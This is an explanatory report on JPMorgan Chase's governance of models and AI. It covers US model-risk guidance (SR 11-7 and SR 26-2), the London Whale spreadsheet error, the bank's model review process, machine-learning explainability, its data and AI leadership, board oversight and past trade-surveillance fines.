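# How JPMorgan Chase governs its use of artificial intelligence

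## What is model risk, and what do US regulators ask of banks?

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, oversees its use of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through model risk management, the policies, reviews and monitoring a bank uses to limit the harm its quantitative models can do. Banks developed these practices for models that price securities, score borrowers and calculate how much capital to hold against losses. US bank supervisors published their main guidance on model risk in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance covers conventional machine learning but not generative AI, which produces text, code or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks over several steps and can act through other software.

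### Models and how they go wrong

In this setting, a model is a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. A credit model, for instance, might use a borrower's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability of default. The bank then uses that estimate to decide whether to lend and how much to charge.

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a supervisory letter better known as SR 11-7, describes both problems. A model may contain fundamental errors that make its outputs inaccurate, or people may use it for the wrong purpose or misunderstand its limits. For example, a bank might fit a model of loan defaults to salaried borrowers in good years. Even if the model contains no errors, it may mislead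 a lender who applies it to self-employed borrowers in a recession.

Validation is the set of checks that show whether a model is sound, performs as expected and suits its use. It rests on a broader principle called effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. The Federal Reserve wrote in 2011 that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Even a skilled reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and has no influence if the trading desk can ignore them.

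### The London Whale

One of the best-known examples of model risk comes from JPMorgan Chase. A US Senate subcommittee found that the bank lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The bank's Chief Investment Office held the positions, which were so large that the London trader behind them, Bruno Iksil, became known as "the London Whale".

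The model at issue calculated value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period at a set level of confidence. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence, its owner should expect to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR does not estimate how large the losses on those days could be. Banks also set limits on VaR. When the estimate exceeds a limit, traders should shrink their positions or ask for a higher limit.

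*JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019), a case study of the bank's risk limits and models, reports that the Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit four days in a row in January 2012. On January 30 the office switched to a new VaR model, and this change, rather than a smaller portfolio, immediately made its reported VaR appear to fall by half.

One of the bank's quantitative modellers developed the new model to measure complex trades more accurately. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the January 2013 report of the bank's management task force, which found that the model ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets that staff had to complete by hand. An internal group that reviewed the model had called this process error-prone, but the bank approved the model and never upgraded its systems to automate the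 calculation.

One of the errors was in a formula. The model needed the relative change in certain market measures, including hazard rates, which express how likely a borrower is to default in a given period. The modeller had intended the spreadsheet to subtract the old value from the new one and divide by the average of the two. The task force found that the spreadsheet divided by their sum, a detail that Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an anonymous case study, takes from its report. Since the sum of two numbers is twice their average, every result came out at half its proper size:

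- Intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2). For a move from 100 to 110, that is 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%.
- In the spreadsheet: (new − old) ÷ (new + old). For the same move, that is 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%.

Markets therefore looked half as volatile as they were, which lowered VaR. The bank discovered several errors only after it had decided to drop the model, and the task force's appendix, quoted in the podcast Dear Analyst, ranks this one as the most significant.

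The evidence does not show that the bad formula caused the whole fall in reported VaR, even though both involved a halving. The new model also differed from the old one in design, and the task force blamed the spreadsheet only in part, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). The losses came from the trades, but the formula made them look safer than they were, just when the limit should have forced someone to decide whether to keep them.

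The deeper weakness may have been the approval process. The office that had breached its limit asked for a new way to measure the breach, and the bank's reviewers formally approved the change. Forensic Legibility argues that the reviewers asked whether the method was defensible and gave too little weight to who stood to gain from it. People disputed whether the formula was an honest mistake. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blamed "sloppy implementation" in remarks reported in International Business Times' *JP Morgan Earnings*, and said that the bank had since strengthened its model review group and reviewed all its VaR models for market risk.

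After the model's failure, the bank entered into consent orders, which are binding agreements to correct problems, on January 14, 2013. The orders were with the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agency that supervises national banks. Two days later, the bank announced the results of its own reviews in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors. A committee of directors had recommended that the board's Risk Policy Committee receive more systematic reports on significant model risk, model approval and model governance, and have a say in hiring or firing the chief risk officer. The board set chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012 at $11.5 million, half the previous year's figure. In the same notice, the bank warned that regulators might see the facts differently. The warning is fair, since much of the detailed account of the model's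 failure comes from the bank.

### What SR 11-7 asked for

The Federal Reserve and the OCC had already issued their guidance, SR 11-7, on April 4, 2011, almost ten months before the Chief Investment Office changed models. The guidance has three parts, and each is relevant to what went wrong.

Its first part covers development, implementation and use. The Federal Reserve asked banks to start with a clear statement of a model's purpose, to check the quality and relevance of the data, and to test whether the model was accurate, robust and stable. Because every model simplifies reality, users also had to allow for uncertainty in its output. They could adjust the output conservatively, give the model less weight, or use it only alongside other models.

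Validation, the second part, applied to everything in a model: inputs, processing, outputs and reports. It applied equally to models that a bank bought from a supplier. In general, the people doing it should have had no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in the verdict. Their work had three elements:

- An evaluation of conceptual soundness, which examines the design and the evidence for it.
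- Ongoing monitoring, which confirms that the bank has implemented the model properly and that it still suits current products and markets.
- Outcomes analysis, which compares the model's estimates with what actually happened. For a VaR model this can mean counting the days on which losses exceeded the estimate, a form of back-testing.

Banks also had to review each model at least once a year to see whether it was working as intended and whether the existing checks were enough.

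The third part, governance, made directors responsible for ensuring that model risk stayed within their tolerance, and called for internal auditors to assess the whole framework. The bank had to keep an inventory of its models and document each one well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked.

A chain of spreadsheets run by hand is hard to reconcile with the first part of this guidance, and an unnoticed processing error is hard to reconcile with the second. The guidance already asked for most of what the bank turned out to lack in 2012, so the failure was not due to missing rules. That is relevant when judging any change to the wording.

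### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew SR 11-7. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced it. The new guidance keeps the main ideas, including effective challenge and the three elements of validation, but its scope is narrower and its tone is much lighter.

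A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method. The agencies excluded simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", and rule-based software that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), pointed out that the definition also no longer covers methods based only on "mathematical" theories. The agencies narrowed the definition of model risk slightly as well. In 2011 it meant any adverse consequences, including damage to a bank's reputation, but the agencies now define it by adverse financial consequences.

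How much scrutiny a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies define by the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it, for example by the size of the portfolio concerned. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for, and a model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier. Alongside materiality, the agencies consider the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A material model warrants much more rigorous oversight.

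The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The old threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick. The higher threshold spares many smaller banks but does not affect JPMorgan Chase, which has trillions of dollars in assets.

The largest change concerns enforcement. SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's summary of the change, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), qualifies this by stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. According to a footnote in the guidance, supervisors can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

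Under another footnote, the principles apply to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models", such as a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of fraud or default. These models often have no theory for a reviewer to check, so under the guidance a validator may instead use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank must work out suitable controls for these systems from its own risk management practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, would follow "in the near future".

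### Would the new guidance catch the 2012 failure?

Most of the guidance would apply to the value-at-risk (VaR) model, at least in principle. A VaR model is a complex statistical method, so the spreadsheet exclusion does not cover it just because it runs in Excel. The model would also rank as highly material, since it measured the risk of a very large portfolio and was meant to keep that risk within a limit.

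The faulty formula is less clear-cut. Taken alone, a subtraction and a division are the simple arithmetic that the agencies excluded. As part of a VaR model, they belong to its construction, which validators should still assess. That seems the better reading, but SR 26-2 gives it less support than SR 11-7 did. SR 11-7 expressly applied validation to "processing" and told banks to confirm that they had implemented a model appropriately. The monitoring section of SR 26-2 refers more loosely to whether the model performs as expected. Among the passages removed, Orrick lists the verification of computer code and the detailed discussion of VaR back-testing, which were the parts of the old guidance closest to the mistake.

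The Federal Reserve still wants model reviewers to be independent enough to stay objective, and it mentions conflicts of interest between teams. But it now says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. It also lets a bank use a model before validation is complete, for instance to meet an urgent business need, if the bank considers the model's limitations and sets suitable controls. A trading office that has just breached its limit could probably claim an urgent need for a new model.

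### Relief or retreat?

Banks had legitimate complaints about the old regime. Examiners long treated SR 11-7 as if it were law, according to the law firm Davis Polk, although many people found it both too prescriptive and unclear in key places. Banks spent heavily on periodic validation, documentation and organisational structures. Reviewers who must fully review trivial models every year have less time for those that could cause billions in losses. On this reading, the agencies have replaced box-ticking with judgement. The London Whale case supports the change, because the model had passed the bank's formal approval process.

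An examiner who finds weak model validation at a bank can no longer criticise the bank simply for departing from the guidance. The examiner must point to a breach of law or an unsafe practice, which is harder to do before anything has gone wrong. In the London Whale case, the consent orders came after the bank had lost the money. Supervisory criticism is useful because it can come earlier, before a weakness causes losses.

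The relief is clear for a small bank with a few simple models. It is less obvious for JPMorgan Chase, where many models are complex and material enough to deserve rigorous review under either text. The bank's main gain is that it no longer faces the prospect of criticism for falling short. The strictness of its reviews now depends more on its own policy, set by an independent function called Model Risk Governance and Review (MRGR).

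## How does the bank review a machine-learning model?

The bank's fullest public account of its model reviews is one page in its annual report, JPMorgan Chase's *Form 10-K* (2025). MRGR sets the policy and normally has to approve a model before anyone uses it.

Suppose a team in the consumer bank builds a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a credit-card customer is to default within a year. The card business wants to use it to set credit limits.

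### From development to approval

The business that uses a model is responsible for its risk. Here, the card business answers for the consequences if the model is wrong or misused, even if MRGR has approved it. Users and developers build the model, install it in the bank's systems and test it. A common test is to train the model on some past accounts and withhold the rest, then check how well it predicts defaults among the withheld accounts. After testing, they refer the model to MRGR.

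Each model has a tier based on its complexity, the exposure attached to it and the bank's reliance on it. The card model would probably rank high on all three. A model of the same design that only chose who receives a marketing email would rank lower, since its mistakes would do less harm. MRGR must approve the tier, a useful check because a business in a hurry has a reason to prefer a low one. The tier also determines which level of MRGR management signs off on the review. The bank's annual report does not give the number of tiers or the thresholds between them.

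The reviewers consider whether the model suits the business's specific purpose. They challenge its method and assumptions, and can run more tests or tell the developers to do so. For the card model, they might ask whether the data include a recession. They might also object if the business wanted to use the model to decide which new applicants to accept, because it has learned only from people who already hold a card, and those the bank turned away could behave differently.

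After approval, the card business must monitor the model's performance for as long as it uses the model. The developers need MRGR's approval again to make a material change.

The bank can make exceptions and let a business use a model before it is reviewed or approved. MRGR may then require steps to contain the risk, and JPMorgan Chase gives the example of a limit on trading. For the card model, an equivalent might be a cap on new credit limits, or a rule that staff must check large increases. These restrictions are the main protection until an independent reviewer confirms that the model works. The bank does not disclose how many exceptions are in force, how long they last or who grants them. This information would be useful because one of the bank's trading offices once changed its risk model just after breaching a limit.

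### Estimations as well as models

The bank calls its rules the Estimations and Model Risk Management Policy. "Estimations" include the output of formal models and figures that rest partly on analysis or judgement, such as budget forecasts. JPMorgan Chase says that some of its models and estimations are based on machine learning or artificial intelligence.

This makes the bank's policy broader in some respects than SR 26-2, which covers only complex quantitative methods and adverse financial consequences. The bank defines the risk to include any adverse consequences of incorrect or misused estimates. A simple spreadsheet forecast could therefore fall outside the guidance but inside the bank's policy. But the bank commits to less for estimations than for models. MRGR sets policy for "certain" estimations, while models require approval before use.

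Brian Maher, then head of product for the bank's AI and machine-learning platforms, told a conference that the model risk function assesses "the risk of each use of ML/AI", according to JPMorgan Chase's *AI and model risk governance* (2023). His description is somewhat broader than the one in the annual report.

The report also predates SR 26-2, so the bank may have changed its policy since, though its later filings give no sign of it. JPMorgan Chase's second-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) was filed on August 6, more than three months after the new guidance came out, and refers readers back to the same page for model risk. JPMorgan Chase's *Pillar 3 Regulatory Capital Disclosures* (2026), a report on its capital for the same quarter, repeats that MRGR approves new models and material changes. The bank doesn't publish its tiers or testing standards, so it could have changed those without the filings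 showing it.

### When 600 customers default instead of 400

Suppose MRGR approves the invented card model and the business applies it to 10,000 accounts. The model predicts that 4% of the customers, or 400, will default within a year, but 6%, or 600, actually do.

Bad luck is a poor explanation if defaults are independent, meaning that one customer's default doesn't change the chance of another's. The number of defaults would vary around 400 with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20, so it would fall between roughly 360 and 440 in 95 years out of 100. A count of 600 is ten standard deviations above 400, and the chance of a count that high is far less than one in a billion.

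Defaults are not independent of one another, because a recession puts many people out of work at once. JPMorgan Chase compares its central economic forecast with an adverse one in which US unemployment averages about two percentage points higher over two years. In the adverse case, its models estimate about $4.4 billion more in credit-card losses.

Even a weak link between customers makes the number of defaults vary much more. If the correlation between any two defaults is 0.01, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101. The standard deviation rises from 20 to 197, so a year with 200 extra defaults would be bad but not unusual.

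The total alone therefore cannot show whether the model is faulty. A reviewer could ask for a breakdown, such as this one, which is also invented:

| Customers | Accounts | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing | 8,000 | 240 (3%) | 250 (3.1%) |
| Recruited through a new website | 2,000 | 160 (8%) | 350 (17.5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 600 (6%) |

A recession would probably have raised defaults in both groups. Here almost all the excess defaults come from the new customers, which suggests that the model was trained on data from people unlike them. The reviewer could require the developers to rebuild the model with data on such customers. Until then, the business could manually raise the predicted default rates for that group or offer them lower limits.

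Credit models take longer to check than trading-risk models because the bank must wait a year to count a year's defaults. For trading risk, it compares its daily trading results with its value-at-risk (VaR) estimates. Under the version of VaR it uses for regulatory capital, the bank expects a loss above the estimate about once in 100 business days. JPMorgan Chase reported no such losses in the second quarter of 2026.

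That result is weak evidence in the model's favor. If bad days are independent, the chance of seeing none in 60 business days is about 55% with a perfectly accurate model, and still about 30% with one that understates risk enough to double their frequency. This is one reason reviewers examine a model's design and assumptions as well as its record.

### What machine learning makes harder

A traditional credit scorecard adds or subtracts points for each fact about a borrower, so a reviewer can read it line by line. A machine-learning model may combine the results of hundreds of decision trees, each of which splits borrowers by a different series of questions. It may predict better, but nobody can tell how it reached a prediction just by reading it. Explainability is how well people can tell why a model gave a particular output. Without it, a reviewer may not notice that a model performs well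 for a bad reason, such as a quirk of the data that will soon disappear.

Any model can become less reliable when customers or conditions change, a problem called drift. The risk is greater with machine learning because it can pick up subtle patterns that break easily. The bank faces a similar problem with the Apple Card, a credit card whose customers it agreed in December 2025 to take over from another issuer in about two years. JPMorgan Chase warns that its estimates may be less certain when the assets it acquires differ from those it used to develop its models. It set aside $2.2 billion for expected credit losses on the deal. It also left the Apple portfolio out of its modelled comparison of economic scenarios while it worked to add the portfolio to its loss model.

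Developers can respond to drift by retraining a model on newer data, but each retraining can change how the model behaves. If they retrained the card model every month, MRGR would have twelve versions a year to consider. Reviewing each one fully would be slow, but without any review, small changes could add up to a model very different from the approved one. A sensible compromise is to approve the retraining procedure and set limits on how much the results can change before the model needs another review. The bank does not explain what it counts as a material change, so outsiders cannot tell whether MRGR does this.

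JPMorgan Chase says changes to models and data cut its risk-weighted assets, one measure of its credit risk, by about $62 billion in the first half of 2026. The changes included modelling work for the Apple Card. Risk-weighted assets help determine how much capital the bank must hold. Because such changes can have large effects, other people should check them too, not just those who propose them, although this fall does not suggest that anything was wrong.

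Bias is also harder to find in a machine-learning model. A lender can remove race from its data and still have a model that treats racial groups differently, because other inputs, such as postcode, act as proxies for race. A machine-learning model can also combine several inputs that look harmless on their own, such as where people shop and what kind of phone they use, into a proxy.

To test for this, a reviewer can compare predictions and outcomes across groups, much as the table above does for old and new customers. If the model predicts that 8% of a group will default and only 5% do, the lender is overcharging or rejecting people who would have repaid. The reviewer can also look for a version of the model that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap between groups. If a lender has no data on race, it has to estimate it, and any errors in the estimate carry over into the test results.

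JPMorgan Chase does not mention fairness tests in its description of MRGR. In an interview with FairPlay, which sells tools for testing AI and governing models, the bank notes that it has invested in the company. The investment does not show that the bank uses FairPlay's tools on its own models.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

One popular way to explain an opaque model uses Shapley values, which were devised in game theory to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Applied to a model, they assign each input a share of the gap between the model's prediction for one customer and its average prediction.

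Suppose the card model uses only two inputs: income and utilisation, which is the share of a credit limit that the customer has used. Its average prediction, the baseline, is a 5% chance of default. For one customer, it gives these results:

- With only the customer's utilisation, the prediction is 9%.
- With only the customer's income, it is 6%.
- With both, it is 12%.

The task is to divide the seven points between 5% and 12%. The credit each input receives depends on which one the calculation adds first, so the method tries both orders and takes the average:

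| Order | Utilisation adds | Income adds |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 4 points (5% to 9%) | 3 points (9% to 12%) |
| Income first | 6 points (6% to 12%) | 1 point (5% to 6%) |
| Average | 5 points | 2 points |

Utilisation therefore accounts for five points and income for two. On its own, high utilisation would add only four points, and low income only one. The other two points arise because the model adds more for high utilisation when income is low, and the method splits them equally between the two inputs.

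The number of orders grows very quickly as inputs are added. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts suited to a particular type of model.

Shapley values describe the model, not the cause of default. Perhaps the customer lost a job and used the card to pay for food, so the job loss caused both the high utilisation and the danger of default. If the customer took out another loan to pay off the card, utilisation and the model's predicted risk would both fall, but the customer would be no less likely to default.

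The method also explains a wrong prediction just as it does a right one. For the website customers in the earlier example, it would divide up a predicted rate that was less than half the true one. The explanation also depends on the choice of baseline. A customer's income may be low compared with all cardholders but normal compared with those the bank only just accepted. Shapley values can show what a model relies on, but a reviewer still needs actual outcomes to judge whether the model should rely on it.

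### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires US lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, or to tell them that they can ask for the reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, lenders cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The research organisation FinRegLab describes these "adverse action" notices as individualised explanations of why a lender denied someone credit or offered them worse terms. It treats the ability to produce them as one of the tests for machine-learning models in lending.

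This duty comes from the act, not model-risk guidance, so it did not lapse with SR 11-7. It gives a lender a strong reason to care about explainability even if bank examiners no longer push for it.

If the hypothetical card model helped to reject an applicant, the lender could use Shapley values to identify high credit utilisation as the main reason. The rejection notice would be accurate only if those values reflected how the model reached its result, and it might not tell the applicant what to do next.

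A counterfactual explanation comes closer to that by identifying a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "We would have approved you if you had used 40% of your credit limit instead of 85%." This advice can go out of date if the bank retrains the model. An applicant who has cut their utilisation to 40% may find that the threshold is now 30%.

### The Explainable AI Center of Excellence

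The bank has done a good deal of research on these problems. J.P. Morgan, its corporate and investment banking brand, describes a firmwide Explainable AI Center of Excellence, led by its AI Research group, set up to study explainability and fairness, share tools with the bank's model builders, and publish in leading academic venues. J.P. Morgan's undated profile *Daniele Magazzeni, PhD* identifies him as the Center's global head and a former professor of AI at King's College London who joined the bank in 2020.

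JPMorgan Chase's *Research Papers* lists 24 papers by AI Research staff and outside co-authors from July 2021 to January 2025. Half have counterfactuals in the title. Several concern "robust" counterfactuals, which should remain valid when the model changes, as with the applicant who cuts their utilisation. Another paper, *SHAP@k*, presents a faster way to find the inputs with the largest Shapley values. That could suit rejection notices, since a lender needs the main reasons, not a precise figure for every input.

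*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) deals with drift. Its method looks for signs that a model has become less accurate before the true outcomes, or "labels", are known, such as whether a customer defaulted. This would be useful for a card model that otherwise takes a year to check. The bank does not state on its list whether MRGR or any business uses these methods, so the papers are better evidence of the bank's expertise than of what it does in practice.

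It is unclear whether the Center still exists in the same form. Manuela Veloso, who founded AI Research and led it for about eight years, left early in 2026 (Xiao, 2026, *JP Morgan AI research founder and head departs*). She had built a team of more than 100 people, the largest AI research team among the 50 banks that the research firm Evident tracks. JPMorgan Chase published nearly 40% of those banks' papers during her time there, according to Evident's *Why AI research really matters* (2026).

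Evident also found that banks generally are moving control of AI from central teams to individual businesses, and now expect their researchers to build more and publish less. If JPMorgan Chase does the same, its explainability specialists may work more closely with the teams whose models they examine. That could put better tools into everyday use, but MRGR would then have a greater need for its own experts.

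## Who is responsible for data and AI at the bank?

MRGR decides whether a model is fit to use, but it does not set the bank's AI strategy, build the shared technology or write the general rules for handling data. Since June 2023, that work has belonged mainly to the Chief Data and Analytics Officer (CDAO), who is responsible for the bank's data and AI strategy and standards.

### A new post in 2023

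The bank created the post to get more out of AI. In his annual shareholder letter that April, Jamie Dimon reported more than 300 uses of AI in production, in areas such as risk, marketing and fraud prevention. On June 21, Dimon and Daniel Pinto, then president and chief operating officer, announced in a memo that Teresa Heitsenrether would lead a new data and analytics unit. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Taps Investment Bank Veteran to Lead the Firm's AI Push* (2023) quotes their aim of using AI "effectively and responsibly" to develop products, raise productivity and improve risk management.

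The unit combined four existing teams, which Banking Dive listed from the memo:

- AI and machine-learning transformation and engagement, under Drew Cukor.
- AI Research, under Manuela Veloso.
- Fusion, a data platform for institutional investors, under Gerard Francis.
- Data assurance and controls, under David Robinson.

Only the last of these had control as its main job, and its head, Robinson, was about to leave the role because the bank wanted Robinson to work solely on cybersecurity. The bank planned to find a replacement. The unit had a formal link to the technology department from the start, because its chief information officer, A.J. Lang, reported to both Heitsenrether and Lori Beer, the bank's chief information officer.

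Heitsenrether had spent eight years running securities services, the business that holds and administers assets for large investors. She launched Fusion there, according to Georgetown University's short biography *Teresa Heitsenrether*, so she had helped create one of the four teams. She already sat on the Operating Committee, the bank's most senior group of executives, and kept her seat when she changed jobs.

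At first she reported to Pinto. By 2025 she reported jointly to Dimon and to Jennifer Piepszak, the new chief operating officer, and led 6,000 employees, according to American Banker's *The Most Powerful Women in Banking, No. 8, Teresa Heitsenrether, JPMorganChase*.

### Promoting AI and setting the rules

Heitsenrether is responsible both for getting more employees to use AI and for writing many of the rules they must follow. American Banker describes her as setting the data and AI strategy, supplying the technology, and maintaining standards for "responsible and controlled AI adoption". Georgetown University likewise lists governance standards and "driving firmwide adoption" of AI among her duties.

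There are good reasons for the same group to build AI systems and set the rules for them. People who build AI systems know where those systems fail, and they can put a rule into the software instead of relying on employees to remember it. For example, if the bank's platform cannot open a confidential file, nobody has to decide whether an employee should paste that file into a chatbot. A separate standards office might write rules that are outdated or that the businesses ignore.

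Heitsenrether told American Banker in 2025 that the bank would have to give AI agents permissions and limit how many decisions they could make by themselves. "All of that is different, and doesn't exist yet," she said. She was also concerned about the quality of the data agents would use. To answer a question about a contract, an agent must identify the current version, but the bank may have three older ones in the same database. The agent may answer from the wrong version, a problem an experienced employee might notice.

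The difficulty is with incentives, because the gains from AI are easier to show than the benefits of good standards. The bank judges AI partly by what it earns or saves, and says this value has grown by 30% to 40% a year since 2020. Heitsenrether acknowledged that the figure was hard to turn into a formal return on investment, but a successful CDAO can still point to it. The bank publishes no comparable figure for good standards, whose main benefit is preventing harm.

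The CDAO's staff also need MRGR's approval for their models, which provides a partial check on the CDAO. This protects the bank best against using a model that is not accurate enough for a particular job.

It helps less when the standard itself is the problem. Suppose the CDAO lets every business keep customer data for ten years and use it to train AI. MRGR might approve each resulting model because it predicts well, even as the bank as a whole accumulates more personal data than it can protect, so somebody else has to question the rule. MRGR may also have less influence than the executives whose projects it reviews, and the bank does not publish how often MRGR rejects a model or makes a business change one.

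### Who checks what

Large banks usually divide control into three "lines of defence". The first is the businesses, including their own data and control staff. The second is independent risk management and compliance, and the third is internal audit. The CDAO reports to the chief executive and the chief operating officer rather than through the risk department, so the office is better understood as part of management than as an independent check on it.

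JPMorgan Chase does not publish a full breakdown of these duties for AI. The table divides them for the hypothetical credit-card model, based on common practice and what the bank has disclosed about the CDAO and MRGR.

| Function | Main duty | Example for the card model |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO's office | Sets data and AI standards | Requires a record of where payment data came from |
| Card business and its control staff | Follow the standards and answer for the model's risk | Check that no accounts are missing and track defaults |
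| MRGR | Reviews and approves the model | Asks whether the model suits new website customers |
| Compliance | Checks that the business obeys the law | Tests whether rejection notices give accurate reasons |
| Internal audit | Checks whether everyone else did their job | Looks for models in use without approval |

The arrangement is weakest where one team relies on another, because a model can be wrong even when every team has done useful work. For example, a technical fault might drop a fifth of website customers from the data. The CDAO's standard may already require complete data, and the card business may assume that the technology staff have complied. MRGR may test the model thoroughly, but only on the customers left in the data. Internal audit could find the fault, but perhaps a year later.

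### New leadership in 2026

Two of the best-known people in the 2023 organisation are leaving within a year of each other. Veloso's departure became public in February 2026. Xiao noted that the bank was announcing higher spending on technology and AI at the time. On July 1, Dimon and Piepszak told staff that Heitsenrether would retire at the end of the year, after nearly four decades at the bank.

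Scot Baldry, the chief technology officer, will take on Teresa Heitsenrether's title and duties in addition to his own. He will not take her place on the 12-person Operating Committee, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Chief Teresa Heitsenrether Plans Year-End Retirement* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. There was no sign by early December that the plan had changed.

One interpretation is that the bank has lowered the rank of the job. Heitsenrether sat on the committee and could raise problems with data or AI there or directly with Dimon. Baldry will have to rely on someone else to raise them with the committee, and will also have another demanding job. The bank is still giving committee seats to new people. Morningstar's *JPMorgan Chase Names Bregje de Best to Succeed Jeremy Barnum* (2026) reported in November that de Best, the bank's next chief financial officer, will get one.

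The other interpretation is that AI no longer needs its own department. In 2023 the bank needed a senior executive to unite scattered teams and persuade the businesses to take part. By 2026 most employees used its AI platform, and the remaining work, such as connecting AI to other systems and controlling what it can access, looked more like ordinary technology management. Putting one person in charge of both AI and technology could reduce delays and arguments over who should fix a faulty data feed.

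The evidence supports the first interpretation as far as formal rank goes, because the previous CDAO sat on the committee and the new one will not. It does not show that the bank cares less about AI. Heitsenrether was on the committee before she became CDAO, so her seat may not have been tied to that post. The bank was also rearranging its top management at the time. *JPMorgan shuffles executive management; Lake to retire* (Kline, 2026) reports that the bank had named two co-presidents on June 25 and that Marianne Lake, a leading candidate to succeed Dimon, was about to retire. Closer integration with technology is a plausible motive, but the published accounts give no reason for the change. The two interpretations are compatible, because a bank can integrate a function by placing it lower in the hierarchy.

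The combination of jobs may matter more for oversight than the missing seat. A chief technology officer has to deliver systems, often by a deadline, and Baldry will also be in charge of the standards those systems must meet. That worsens the conflict that already existed under Heitsenrether and makes MRGR's independence more important. In October, Beer said that this was "one of the most important times" to balance risk and innovation, according to *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs underscore security in AI plans* (Holland, 2026). Under the new arrangement, Baldry will do much of that balancing.

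### What the board oversees

Above these executives is the board of directors, which has 11 members, all independent except Dimon. In its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting, JPMorganChase (2026) states that the full board oversees "cybersecurity risk and AI matters". Two committees add oversight of the relevant risk framework and controls:

- The Risk Committee oversees independent risk management, the main risk policies, and cases where the bank exceeds the amount of risk it has agreed to take. It met seven times in 2025.
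- The Audit Committee oversees internal audit and the system of internal controls. It met 15 times.

A third committee, on public responsibility, oversees fair lending and the treatment of consumers. The bank does not mention AI when it describes the committee's duties, but they would seem to cover a credit model that treated racial groups differently.

Because the full board oversees AI, no director can treat it as another committee's problem. But the board met only ten times in 2025 and had the whole bank to consider, so the detailed work must happen in the committees or among executives. The directors then depend on what those executives choose to tell them. For the same reason, a committee of directors asked for more systematic reports on model risk after the London Whale losses.

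JPMorganChase also says that its directors' training in 2025 included "technology, AI and cybersecurity updates", and that AI was among the risks investors often asked about. It does not disclose how many hours the directors spent on AI, what figures they received or whether they turned anything down. The proxy statement is therefore good evidence of who has the duty to oversee AI, but it offers little information about how well they do it.

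The board's Markets Compliance Committee also deals with data. It covers trading venues and "trade surveillance data feeds", a narrow subject for the directors of such a large company, but one they had reason to watch closely.

### Billions of orders that nobody monitored

Banks must watch their own and their clients' trading for signs of misconduct, such as placing orders to mislead other traders and then cancelling them. Software does much of this work by searching records of orders and trades. In 2021, while connecting to a new exchange, JPMorgan Chase found that its surveillance had not been working properly on several trading venues.

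The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2024), which regulates US futures markets, traced the fault to data feeds that the bank had not set up correctly. The bank failed to monitor billions of order messages on one US exchange between 2014 and 2021. The bank said most of them came from three large algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange.

The bank checked for missing data every quarter but left out the feeds that came directly from exchanges. Staff assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. But even if an exchange's records were perfect, the bank would still be missing data if its own systems failed to take them in.

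In the OCC's *Consent Order* of March 2024, the agency found wider problems. The bank had missed billions of instances of trading on at least 30 venues around the world. It also lacked adequate governance over the venues where it traded and adequate controls over its data. The OCC called these practices unsafe or unsound. Three regulators fined the bank:

| Regulator | Penalty | Period of the failures |
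|---|---|---|
| OCC | $250 million | Since at least 2019 |
| Federal Reserve | $98.2 million | 2014 to 2023 |
| CFTC | $200 million, with a credit of up to $100 million for the other two | 2014 to 2021 on the main exchange |

With the full credit, the total comes to about $448 million. The bank neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings, but it admitted to the CFTC the facts about the size and causes of the gaps. The CFTC had already issued an order against the bank in September 2020 over surveillance failures between 2008 and 2016.

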